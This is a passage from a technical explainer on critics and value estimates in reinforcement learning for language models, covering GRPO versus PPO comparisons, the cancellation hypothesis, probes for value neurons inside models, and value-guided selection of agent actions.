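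Venkatraman and colleagues compared GRPO's group average, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic by training a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and on Sudoku, where the model filled in one cell per turn. They ran the reasoning puzzle experiment twice, once with groups of eight answers and once with single answers, where a group average isn't possible.

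The privileged critic gave the best results in all four experiments, although each comparison used only two or three training runs per method. In the programming task, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, and the privileged critic beat both even though its only extra information was the other three answers in the group and their scores. The biggest improvement was in Sudoku. To judge a move halfway through, an ordinary critic has to determine whether the grid can still be completed, which means solving much of the puzzle, while a critic given the solution only has to compare the grid with it.

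A critic that forecasts better doesn't always produce a better model. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, a privileged critic explained 97 per cent of the variation in rewards by the last token of an answer, and an ordinary critic 53 per cent, but the models trained with them differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on held-out problems. Near the start of an answer, the two critics forecast rewards about equally well. In a short mathematics answer, knowing the solution may help the critic only after the model has made most of its choices, whereas a Sudoku game can go wrong at many turns.

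Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which guards against bad critics by taking a weighted average of the group baseline and the critic's forecast. With equal weights, a group baseline of 0.25 and a forecast of 0.65 give a combined baseline of 0.45. The method sets the weight by how well the combination predicts actual rewards, so a poor critic has little influence. In their experiments, TETHER consistently improved on an ordinary critic and did at least about as well as the group baseline alone.

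Another possibility is a *generative critic*, which reasons in writing before it gives a number. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest this for future work, and add that it could use tools the policy doesn't have. Writing would also let the critic take as many steps of computation as the evaluation requires. Doing this at every token would take a lot of compute, so developers would probably have to choose a few points in each answer to evaluate.

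### When a critic is worth its cost

Critics have a stronger record outside language models. De Oliveira and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler critic-free methods on five standard control tasks, ten times each. PPO did much better on every task except CartPole, a short task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged runner has to move forward, none of the critic-free methods learned anything without discounting. The researchers attribute this to HalfCheetah runs always lasting the full time, whereas the other tasks can end early, which separates good runs from bad ones.

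The comparison put GRPO at a disadvantage. The researchers formed its groups from eight parallel simulations with different starting states, whereas a language model can answer the same prompt many times. The group average therefore mixed unrelated episodes, and smaller groups did better than larger ones. PPO also updated after every 128 steps, while the critic-free methods used complete episodes.

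Wei and colleagues tested the two methods more evenly, with the same objective for updating the policy and the same number of attempts per update, or *batch size*. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, in three settings:

- **Control.** Small networks learned HalfCheetah and Pendulum, which involves swinging up and balancing a pole, in episodes of 5, 25 or 200 steps.
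- **Mathematics.** A model with 3 billion parameters learned from 10,000 problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens.
- **Terminal tasks.** A model with 4 billion parameters worked on a computer by typing commands, for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Hidden tests scored the result.

They also varied how much PPO relied on its critic, using VAPO's formula. The actual reward's weight at the first token of a long answer was almost zero with heavy reliance ($\alpha = 0.1$), 14 per cent with medium reliance ($\alpha = 0.5$) and 51 per cent with light reliance ($\alpha = 1.5$).

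They expected the result to depend on batch size because a larger batch reduces random noise but not bias. They measure how closely an update points in the direction of the true policy gradient, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that the directions match, and 0 means that the update is no better than a random direction. For a batch of size $B$, the average cosine is approximately

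$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here $c$ is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach, and $\nu$ is the *noise scale*, the batch size at which the noise is as large as the signal. An imperfect critic can lower both. In an invented example, PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$.

| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
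| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

PPO is much better at small batch sizes, but its bias prevents it from getting past 0.8. GRPO catches up at a batch size of 1,500 and does better than PPO above that. If PPO relied less on the critic, its $c$ would be closer to 1, and GRPO would need a larger batch to overtake it.

The researchers tested this in the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula predicted the measured cosines well, with a typical error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's updates always had a lower $c$ than GRPO's, and a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale in HalfCheetah also rose with the length of the task, from 144 for 5 steps to 4,032 for 200 steps, where a single reward at the end gives little information about any one action.

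The training results mostly followed this pattern. In Pendulum, GRPO overtook PPO that relied heavily on its critic at a batch size of 4 for 5-step episodes, 256 for 25-step episodes, and 65,536 for 200-step episodes. In the longest HalfCheetah episodes, PPO that relied moderately or lightly on its critic still outperformed GRPO at the largest batch size. De Oliveira and colleagues used only eight simulations at a time, so their results come from the range in which a critic helps most.

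The pattern was similar for language models. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks, in per cent.

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, medium reliance | PPO, light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
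| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On terminal tasks, the better version of PPO led by 4.7 points at a batch size of 128 and by 5.9 at 512, but all three methods tied at 2,048. In mathematics, GRPO had caught up by the time the batch size reached 1,024. Only the version of PPO that relied heavily on the critic ended up clearly behind, as the account of bias predicts.

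Some of PPO's lead may come from seeing more tasks in each batch. On the terminal tasks, GRPO used groups of 16 answers per task, so a batch of 128 answers covered only 8 tasks. PPO needs only one answer per task, so its batch covered 128. This advantage is fair, since the critic makes single answers usable, but it means the lead doesn't measure only how well the critic assigns credit to individual tokens.

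The critic also saved computation when the budget was small. On terminal tasks, PPO with medium reliance at a batch size of 128 matched GRPO at 512, using an estimated 91 hours of GPU time compared with 342. The PPO figure excludes the critic's initial training, which took about 50 hours and served all the PPO runs. A developer who needed only one run would have used about 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. At a batch size of 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less computation.

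Wei and colleagues had the resources for only one training run for each terminal result, and the error margins cover only repeated tests of the same trained model. A gap of nearly 6 points is probably real, but a second run could change its size. They used one fairly small starting model in each language setting and a fixed number of updates. They also didn't measure how $c$ and $\nu$ changed during language-model training, so the scores there are consistent with the bias–variance account but don't confirm it. The mathematics and terminal tasks differ in many ways besides length, so the later tie on terminal tasks doesn't show that length caused the delay.

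### How critic-free training can assign credit

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but models trained with it still learn which steps are useful. This is partly because a token that makes no difference to the result appears about as often in good answers as in bad ones, so the updates to its probability tend to cancel out over many answers. Two papers from 2026 investigate this in more detail.

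The *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* starts with systems in which every step is differentiable, so the effect of a small change on the final return can be calculated. Backpropagation works backwards from the end to find how the return would change with each earlier state. The average of these gradients over possible futures is the gradient of the value function, so the learner gets information about value without a critic.

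In a language model, choosing a token breaks this chain because the chosen token doesn't change smoothly. But attention provides a second route, since it lets each position use the internal states of all earlier ones. The training signal for a late token can flow back through attention and adjust how the model processes the early tokens. The paper argues that the part lost at the choice of a token is small when the model is nearly certain what to write next, as it is for most tokens.

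The similarity has limits. The backward signal in the idealised system starts from the slope of the reward, whereas in GRPO it starts from the advantage multiplied by the slope of each token's log-probability. The advantage is the same for every token in the answer. The signal can spread through attention, but it doesn't necessarily assign credit to the right step.

The paper's main experiment doesn't settle this. The researchers took versions of a 1-billion-parameter model from different stages of pre-training and taught them to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. They used the theory to predict which versions would gain most from reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was about 0.60. But the answer is a single token, and the reward is the probability the model gives that token, so there is no long answer to distribute credit over.

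Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured how individual GRPO updates changed the probability of every token. Nearly half of the tokens became less likely despite being in correct answers, or more likely despite being in wrong ones. Correct and wrong answers had similar proportions of tokens that became more likely. These unexpected changes largely stopped when the researchers trained only on correct answers.

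They explain it by the way tokens affect one another. All the tokens share the same parameters, so an update that makes a token more likely in one answer can also make it more likely in another. To a first approximation, the change in the log-probability of token $j$ is

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k} A_k \langle g_j, g_k\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $A_k$ is the advantage of token $k$, and $\langle g_j, g_k\rangle$ measures how similar the gradients of the two tokens are. This similarity is usually close to zero unless the tokens are the same word or symbol and the model was unsure about both. For two identical tokens with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, it contains the factor $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. If both probabilities are 0.99, the factor is only 0.0001.

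In the earlier group of four answers, a phrase that appears in all of them gets one push of +1.73 and three of −0.58, which add up to about zero. A step that appears only in the correct answer gets the full +1.73, and one that also appears in a single wrong answer gets +1.15. These sums assume that the appearances affect one another equally. The update therefore favours what distinguishes good answers from bad ones, even though no critic has scored the individual steps. Cheng and colleagues call this the *cancellation hypothesis*.

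They tested whether the favoured tokens were useful by having the model finish many answers from just before and just after a token, then comparing the success rates. Tokens that had become more likely were more useful than those that had become less likely, in both correct and wrong answers. The difference grew with the batch size and with the number of answers per prompt, which may partly explain why GRPO did so well with large batches in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

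Training became substantially worse when the researchers put correct and wrong answers into separate updates, which prevents them from cancelling. They also tried to strengthen the cancellation by keeping all the answers to a prompt in the same update and balancing the numbers of correct and wrong answers. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8 to 45.0 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters, from 31.9 to 36.1 for one with 1.7 billion, and from 49.1 to 50.8 for one with 4 billion. The largest gain is partly due to a low baseline, because ordinary training of that model had collapsed. Balancing also discards some answers the model has already generated. All these tests used mathematics problems with right or wrong answers, so it isn't clear that cancellation works as well in long tasks where attempts have little in common.

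### "Just more slowly"

Sutskever's claim that anything a value function does can be done without one, "just more slowly", fits the theory behind these results. The group comparison has little or no bias, so with enough attempts the update should point in nearly the right direction. In Wei and colleagues' terminal results, the model trained without a critic needed a batch four times as large and nearly four times as much computation to reach the same score. With large batches, training without a critic wasn't slower. But in the longest HalfCheetah episodes, GRPO never matched PPO with medium or light reliance on its critic, even with 65,536 attempts per update, so matching PPO without a critic can take more attempts than anyone has tried.

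Sutskever told Patel that a value function could let a model learn sooner. In the simple form of reinforcement learning he described, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and it learns nothing until then. Suppose it spends a thousand steps on one approach to a programming problem and concludes that the approach is unpromising. A value function could turn that conclusion into a training signal for the decision to try the approach, long before there is a solution to grade. Similarly, a chess player who has just lost a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong.

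That kind of learning depends on bootstrapping, and current critics provide little of it. Venkatraman and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 throughout, so they could compute the training signal only after the final reward. In Wei and colleagues' control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of PPO with light reliance on the critic, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the benefit in those tasks came from a better baseline.

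Learning from unfinished attempts would save the most when attempts take a lot of computation. Generating them took about 80 per cent of GRPO's computation on the terminal tasks, not counting the computers that ran the agents' commands. But using a critic's forecast before the outcome is known requires a critic that is accurate in the middle of a task. When Wei and colleagues relied that heavily on their critic in mathematics, it helped with small batches but hurt with large ones.

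## Value estimates found inside language models

A language model trained without a critic may still contain much of the information a critic would supply. To solve hard problems, it has to favour steps that tend to lead to correct answers, so its probabilities might reflect how well each step is likely to turn out. The internal activity that produces those probabilities might also contain a forecast of the outcome. Researchers have looked for value estimates in both.

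### Calculating values from probabilities

For one idealised kind of policy, we can calculate differences in value directly from the probabilities. Suppose an agent wants a high return but also receives a bonus for varying its choices. In each state, it picks the probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \tau \sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

The second sum, with its minus sign, is the *entropy* of the choice. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if every action is equally likely. The number $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus.

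Once the agent has found the best probabilities, shifting a little probability from action $b$ to action $a$ can't raise the total. The shift changes the expected value in proportion to $Q(a) - Q(b)$, and the bonus in proportion to $-\tau\,[\log\pi(a) - \log\pi(b)]$. These two effects must cancel, so $Q(a) - \tau\log\pi(a)$ has to be the same for every action. If we call this number $V$, then

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}$$

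An action's log-probability is therefore its advantage divided by $\tau$. (Here $V$ and $Q$ are "soft" values, which count future bonuses as well as rewards.)

In state B of the two-state task, the safe option is worth 2 and the gamble 1.5. With $\tau = 0.5$, the best policy plays safe with probability 0.731 and gambles with probability 0.269. An observer who knows only $\tau$ and these probabilities can calculate the gap between the two values. The logarithm of the odds, $\log(0.731/0.269)$, is 1, and multiplying it by $\tau$ gives a gap of 0.5. But the observer can't recover the values themselves, because 102 and 101.5 would produce the same probabilities. An observer who wrongly assumed that $\tau$ was 1 would get a gap of 1.

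### Rewards implied by preference training

When developers train a language model on human preferences, they usually penalise it for moving away from an earlier version of itself, the *reference model*, instead of giving it a bonus for variety. The same derivation then gives, for a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V(x)$$

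where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The left-hand side is the model's *implicit reward* for the answer. It equals the actual reward minus a number that depends only on the prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this equation to train a model without a separate reward model or a critic. DPO learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, so $V(x)$ cancels out of the difference between the answers' rewards. Suppose training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other. With $\beta = 1$, their implicit rewards differ by $\log 2 - \log 0.5$, or about 1.39. The standard statistical model of preferences then predicts that people will choose the first answer 80 per cent of the time. If they actually choose it 90 per cent of the time, DPO pushes the two probabilities further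 apart.

Rafailov and colleagues applied the equation to single tokens in a 2024 paper, _From r to Q\*_, whose subtitle describes a language model as "secretly a Q-function". Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so if the only reward comes at the end, the token's $Q$ is the value of the longer text. For each token, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is then the value after the token minus the value before it. Adding these differences over a whole answer cancels the values in the middle and leaves the final reward minus the value of the prompt, as in DPO.

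All of this holds only if the policy is optimal for that reward. The true gap in B is 0.5, but an untrained agent that picks each action there half the time has log-odds of 0, which would imply that the two actions are equally good. An agent that copies demonstrators who play safe nine times out of ten has log-odds of 2.2, which implies a gap of 1.1 at $\tau = 0.5$.

We can always find some values that would make a given policy optimal, just as we can find a utility function that any behaviour maximises, but those values may not predict anything. A newly pre-trained model gives high probability to text that people often write, including common mistakes. Reinforcement learning moves its probabilities towards what earns reward, but developers stop long before the model is optimal. So the equation is a reason to look for value information inside a model, but it doesn't guarantee that the information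 is there.

### Predicting success from internal activity

To look for a value estimate inside a language model, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate model, to predict some quantity from the language model's internal activity. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proves that when only a correct answer earns reward, a probe trained to tell future successes from future failures recovers the value function, provided the probe is flexible enough to represent it. Many studies that tried to predict correctness or confidence were in effect looking for value.

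Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces at each token. They then removed the numbers that mattered least to the probe. With less than 1 per cent of the numbers left, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining positions *value neurons*.

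These predictions are only moderately good before the model starts its answer. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Value neurons averaged 67 per cent over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 52 per cent for the models' stated confidence. But the length of the question alone gave 62 per cent, and for the smallest model it predicted success better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 80 per cent.

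The positions of the value neurons also partly answer Patel's question of whether something like a value function could arise from pre-training. Xu and colleagues compared a pre-trained model with two models that other developers had made from it by reinforcement learning. They selected the top 1 per cent of positions in each model, then divided the number of positions two models shared by the total number selected in either. The overlap was 28 to 29 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for random selections. This suggests that the pre-trained model already had much of the structure the probe relies on.

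Next, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. The model has 7 billion parameters and normally solves 75.2 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. For comparison, they zeroed random neurons and neurons chosen by Wanda, a general measure of importance.

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Without random neurons | Without Wanda's choices |
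|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another.

The model's reasoning clearly depends on something in these positions, but it may not be the value estimate. A position that helps the probe predict success could also carry other information that every reasoning step uses, and setting the position to zero erases that too. Recall may be less affected because the answers are short, whereas small errors can build up over a long derivation. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and warn that probes trained on different samples might select different neurons, and that the selected positions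 might overlap with those where activity is unusually large. They credit an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

### Using the signal to guide a search

Xu and colleagues also looked for temporal-difference errors. They split each answer into paragraphs and estimated the model's chance of success after each one by running the model repeatedly from that point. A paragraph's error is the change in that chance. They trained a second probe to predict this error and called the positions the probe relied on *dopamine neurons*. In one example, a single neuron's activity rose sharply when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a logical mistake.

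The probe's predictions were weaker than this example suggests. For paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the measured errors, averaged over all layers of one model. A perfect match would be 1. Including changes of 10 points or more lowered the correlation to 0.15.

Even so, the probe was useful for choosing between alternatives. The model wrote four versions of each paragraph, and the probe picked the one to keep. The table shows average accuracy on MATH500 across three models.

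| How the program picks a paragraph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dopamine neurons | 72.3% |
| The model's own estimate that the paragraph is correct | 67.3% |
| At random | 66.1% |
| Implicit reward | 63.5% |

The probe's lead is less consistent than it looks from the averages. It beat the best alternative for each model by 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 points, where the alternatives included a majority vote over complete answers.

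The last row shows a test of the equation behind DPO. Xu and colleagues calculated each paragraph's implicit reward by comparing its log-probability under the trained model and the base model. On average, choosing by this reward was worse than choosing at random, though it was 2.1 points better on the easier school problems. So the implicit reward can contain useful information about value, but in real models it is not a reliable guide.

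### Comparing possible next tokens

A probe can predict success across many problems just by detecting which ones are hard. But to choose an action, a model has to compare different actions in the same situation, and the problem's difficulty doesn't help with that.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, tested this directly on 500 mathematics problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one attempt at each problem, they chose a point where the model's uncertainty about the next token was unusually high. They then tried every next token with a probability of at least 1 per cent, and ran the model 128 times from each to measure how often it reached the right answer.

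The measured success rates of the best and worst tokens at a given point differed by 7.3 percentage points on average. Among pairs of tokens whose rates differed by at least 8 points, a probe on four of the model's internal numbers ranked 58.7 per cent correctly. That figure is somewhat too high because the probe was the best of many combinations of layer and probe size. But two internal numbers selected in this experiment also ranked tokens correctly 57 per cent of the time at other points in the same attempts, where the model was less uncertain.

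Sampling noise limits how well any probe could do here. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, an estimate from 128 runs has a standard error of 4.4 points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 6.3 points. Some of the 8-point differences in the data must therefore have the wrong sign, and even a perfect probe would be marked wrong on those pairs.

The model's own log-probabilities ranked the pairs correctly only 50.9 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. If the model were close to the idealised policy described earlier, it would give higher probabilities to the more valuable tokens. Yang and colleagues chose points where the model was unsure, so the probabilities might rank pairs more accurately elsewhere. At the points they chose, the model has information about which token is better, but its choice hardly reflects it.

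One reason is that the probe reads the model's activity after the model has processed the candidate token, which is too late to affect the choice of that token when the model is writing normally. A program can try each token, read the probe's forecast and go back, much like the chess agents that rate the position after every legal move.

Yang and colleagues built such a program and tested it on 100 problems they had not used to train the probe. At up to 64 uncertain points per attempt, the program inserted the token the probe rated highest. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, from 50.2 to 54.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the gain: 0.6 to 8.3 points). Picking at random from the same tokens raised accuracy by 1.6 points, with an interval that included zero. The probe probably added something, but 100 problems are too few to tell how much.

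### Whether the model uses its estimates

An outside program made the choices in these searches, so they don't show that the model itself uses the value information. To test that, researchers have to change the estimate and see whether the model behaves differently.

In an early experiment of this kind, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, 2024) had Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, play a game with two choices per round. The first choice earned no reward but determined which rewards the second could bring. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. It often found the best strategy, and Q-learning described its choices better than a rule based only on immediate rewards.

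The researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference errors of the fitted Q-learning model. When they switched this feature off, Llama earned less and its choices became less like Q-learning. Switching off a feature that had almost no correlation with these errors did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning.

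Llama therefore relied on the feature, though perhaps not specifically to learn about reward. Demircan and colleagues found similar error signals when the model predicted a sequence of names, a task with no rewards. A general surprise signal would help with both tasks, and some dopamine signals in rats also track surprises unrelated to reward.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, tested an estimate closer to an ordinary value function. With a language model's help, they wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule such as "include a dash" and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. They fed these conversations to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In paragraphs written after the player had worked out the rule, they measured how the model's activity changed once the text satisfied it. The average change gave a direction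 in the model's activity, which they call the value axis.

This direction also affected Qwen's behavior on tasks unrelated to the game. When Qwen worked on competition mathematics, its activity along the direction dropped just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. When the researchers increased the activity, Qwen changed its approach less often and was more likely to write that its attempt would succeed. Decreasing the activity had the opposite effects. In programming tasks, increasing it made Qwen write fewer explanatory comments.

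Qwen appears to decide whether to continue by using a running estimate of how well things are going, but it doesn't seem to use that estimate to compare options. When the researchers raised the value of one option in a list in the prompt, Qwen was no more likely to pick it. They also used DPO to train versions of the model to pick one word from a list. After training, that word had the highest value on the axis in only 36 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent. The axis behaves more like $V$, which rates the current situation, than like a set of $Q$ values. However, Jiang and colleagues studied mainly this model, and other ways of constructing the axis might give different results.

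### "Diagnostic, not causal"

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) appear to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their probe distinguished a 3-billion-parameter model's correct solutions from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.95. After only the first step of a solution, the probe's AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the text of that step. The model's confidence ratings were 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

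They then tried to use this signal to correct the errors in four ways.

- **Steering.** They subtracted the direction associated with errors from the model's activity as it wrote. Accuracy rose by 4 points at most, and strong steering lowered it by 6 points in the smaller of two models.
- **Selection.** The smaller model wrote 12 solutions, and the probe chose one. This gave 62 per cent accuracy, against 56 for a random choice and 75 for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 was correct for 88 per cent of the problems.
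- **Revision.** Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking only when the first answer really was wrong raised it by 1 point.
- **Replacement.** They copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt. In the smaller model, accuracy fell from 65 to 35 per cent, and a half-and-half blend of old and new states reduced it to zero.

The one apparent exception was on problems that the larger model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, where subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent. But these percentages match 5 and 7 correct answers out of 15, so the improvement could easily be chance.

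Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", like a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. But a thermometer reading can still lead a patient to take medicine. A model uses a signal if changing the signal changes what the model does, and accuracy is a poor measure of that. In the two-state task, lowering the table-based agent's estimate for waiting makes it earn less, but raising the estimate changes nothing. Editing a correct estimate can't make this agent do better, even though the estimate causes its choice.

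The two sets of results are compatible because Jiang and colleagues changed how confidently the model continued, while Yuan and colleagues tried to make it reason correctly. A signal that its approach is failing may make a model go back and try again, but the model still has to find a better approach. The two groups also used different models and directions, so they may not have changed the same signal.

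The poor results for selection probably have another cause. The AUC of 95 per cent comes from comparing solutions to different problems, where recognising the hard problems helps. When Yuan and colleagues compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, the probe's scores overlapped heavily, although their averages still differed. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the averages were 0.45 for correct solutions and 0.50 for wrong ones. Like Yang and colleagues' results for tokens, this suggests that models represent how hard a problem is much more clearly than which of several attempts is better.

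### Training a model with its own estimate

A forecast of how hard a prompt is can still be a useful baseline in training. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) present POISE, a method that estimates this baseline from the model's own activity instead of averaging a large group of answers or training a separate critic. The estimate comes from a linear probe that they update throughout training.

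The model writes two answers to each prompt. The probe predicts the average reward for that prompt from the hidden states of the prompt and one answer, along with a measure of the model's uncertainty as it wrote that answer. This prediction is the baseline for the *other* answer. If the first answer is correct, the second is wrong, and their baselines are 0.3 and 0.4, respectively, the advantages are +0.7 and −0.4.

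The swap is necessary because, as with a privileged critic, the baseline must not depend on the answer it is used to evaluate. When Choi and colleagues used each answer's own prediction as its baseline, the model averaged 40.7 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1 per cent with the full method and 25.8 per cent before training.

With only two answers per prompt, a developer can include more prompts in each batch. If a batch contains $B$ answers in total, with $m$ answers to each prompt, the variance of the update is

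$$\frac{\Sigma_w + m\,\Sigma_b}{B}$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variance between answers to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ is the variance between prompts. If the two are equal, eight answers per prompt give three times the variance of two answers per prompt, since $1 + 8$ is three times $1 + 2$. This calculation assumes that the baseline is equally good in both cases. In GRPO it isn't, because a smaller group gives a noisier average.

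Choi and colleagues compared three methods, using the same computing budget for each and training on mathematics, code, science and other subjects. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | Answers per prompt | 4-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| Other answer's reward as baseline | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
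| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

The method in the second row also uses two answers per prompt, so comparing it with POISE shows what the probe adds. The probe improved the average by about 1.7 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. POISE also scored slightly higher than PPO with a full-sized critic in the mathematics experiment, by 50.1 to 49.3 per cent, and had a higher average on the wider set of subjects. The probe takes far less compute to train than a second language model.

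Using the probe in training makes an implicit value explicit, so developers can train with a value function without building a large separate critic. But POISE produces only one forecast per answer, so every token in the answer still gets the same advantage. Choi and colleagues suggest extending it to individual tokens. The probe would then have to detect how the chance of success changes within an answer. Xu and colleagues' probes could do this only roughly, even for whole paragraphs.

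## Adding a value estimate to a language-model agent as it acts

A forecast of success can also help a model after training. Developers leave the model unchanged, let it propose several answers or actions, and have a program choose among them using a score. The methods differ in how often the program scores the model's work and how much of that work it discards.

| Method | What the scorer reads | What the program does with the score | Cost compared with one attempt |
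|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The task and the work so far | Continues, revises or gives up | One extra model call per check |
| Best-of-N | N finished attempts | Keeps the one with the highest score | N times as much, plus scoring |
| Process reward model | The work so far and one new step | Accepts, rejects or ranks steps | One scoring call per step |
| Value-guided decoding | Several possible continuations | Adds the best one to the answer | Several continuations at each point, plus scoring |
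| Tree search | Many partial attempts | Goes back to promising ones and extends them | Often tens of times as much |

### Asking a model how well it is doing

The simplest way to add a value estimate is to prompt a language model for one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent booking a flight from New York to London for under $500. The prompt lists what the agent has done so far, such as opening the page for a $489 flight, and the model estimates the agent's probability of success from 0 to 1. This number is an explicit value estimate, although nobody trained the model specifically to give one.

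A program can get a finer score from the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies. *LATTS* (2025) scores a step of reasoning by the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when it judges that step. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) has the model grade an attempt from A to T and averages the 20 possible grades, weighted by their probabilities.

These scores are often too crude to separate similar options. According to *Agent Alpha* (2026), small changes to the prompt can shift a model's scores unpredictably, so the paper's program shows the scorer all the alternative actions together. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined one model's scores for 180 runs on 36 computer tasks, each with both successful and failed runs. The median gap in scores was only 0.049, and on 14 of the tasks it was below 0.02.

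### Choosing the best of N attempts

A model that scores finished attempts is usually called a *verifier*, and it serves as a reward model. *SWE-World* (2026) tested one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The agent solved 55.0 per cent with one attempt and 68.2 per cent when the verifier chose one of eight attempts. This verifier writes out the test results it expects before scoring an attempt. Two other verifiers that used only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" reached about 59.5 per cent.

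For computer-use agents, *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) turns each complete run into a written account and has a model compare the accounts. A model can also judge its own attempts. On part of a web-research benchmark, Nemotron 3.5 chose among three of its own attempts and recovered about 70 per cent of the gap between an average attempt and always choosing the best of the three.

An imperfect scorer can make more attempts harmful. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers are right and 69 per cent are wrong in ways the scorer recognises. The other 1 per cent contain a flaw it can't detect, and it rates them highest of all. It gives right answers 0.8, ordinary wrong ones 0.3 and the flawed ones 0.95. The program picks a right answer if the group contains at least one and no flawed answer, which has probability

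$$0.99^N - 0.69^N$$

| Number of answers | Chance of picking a right answer | Average score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 73% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 53% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.90 |

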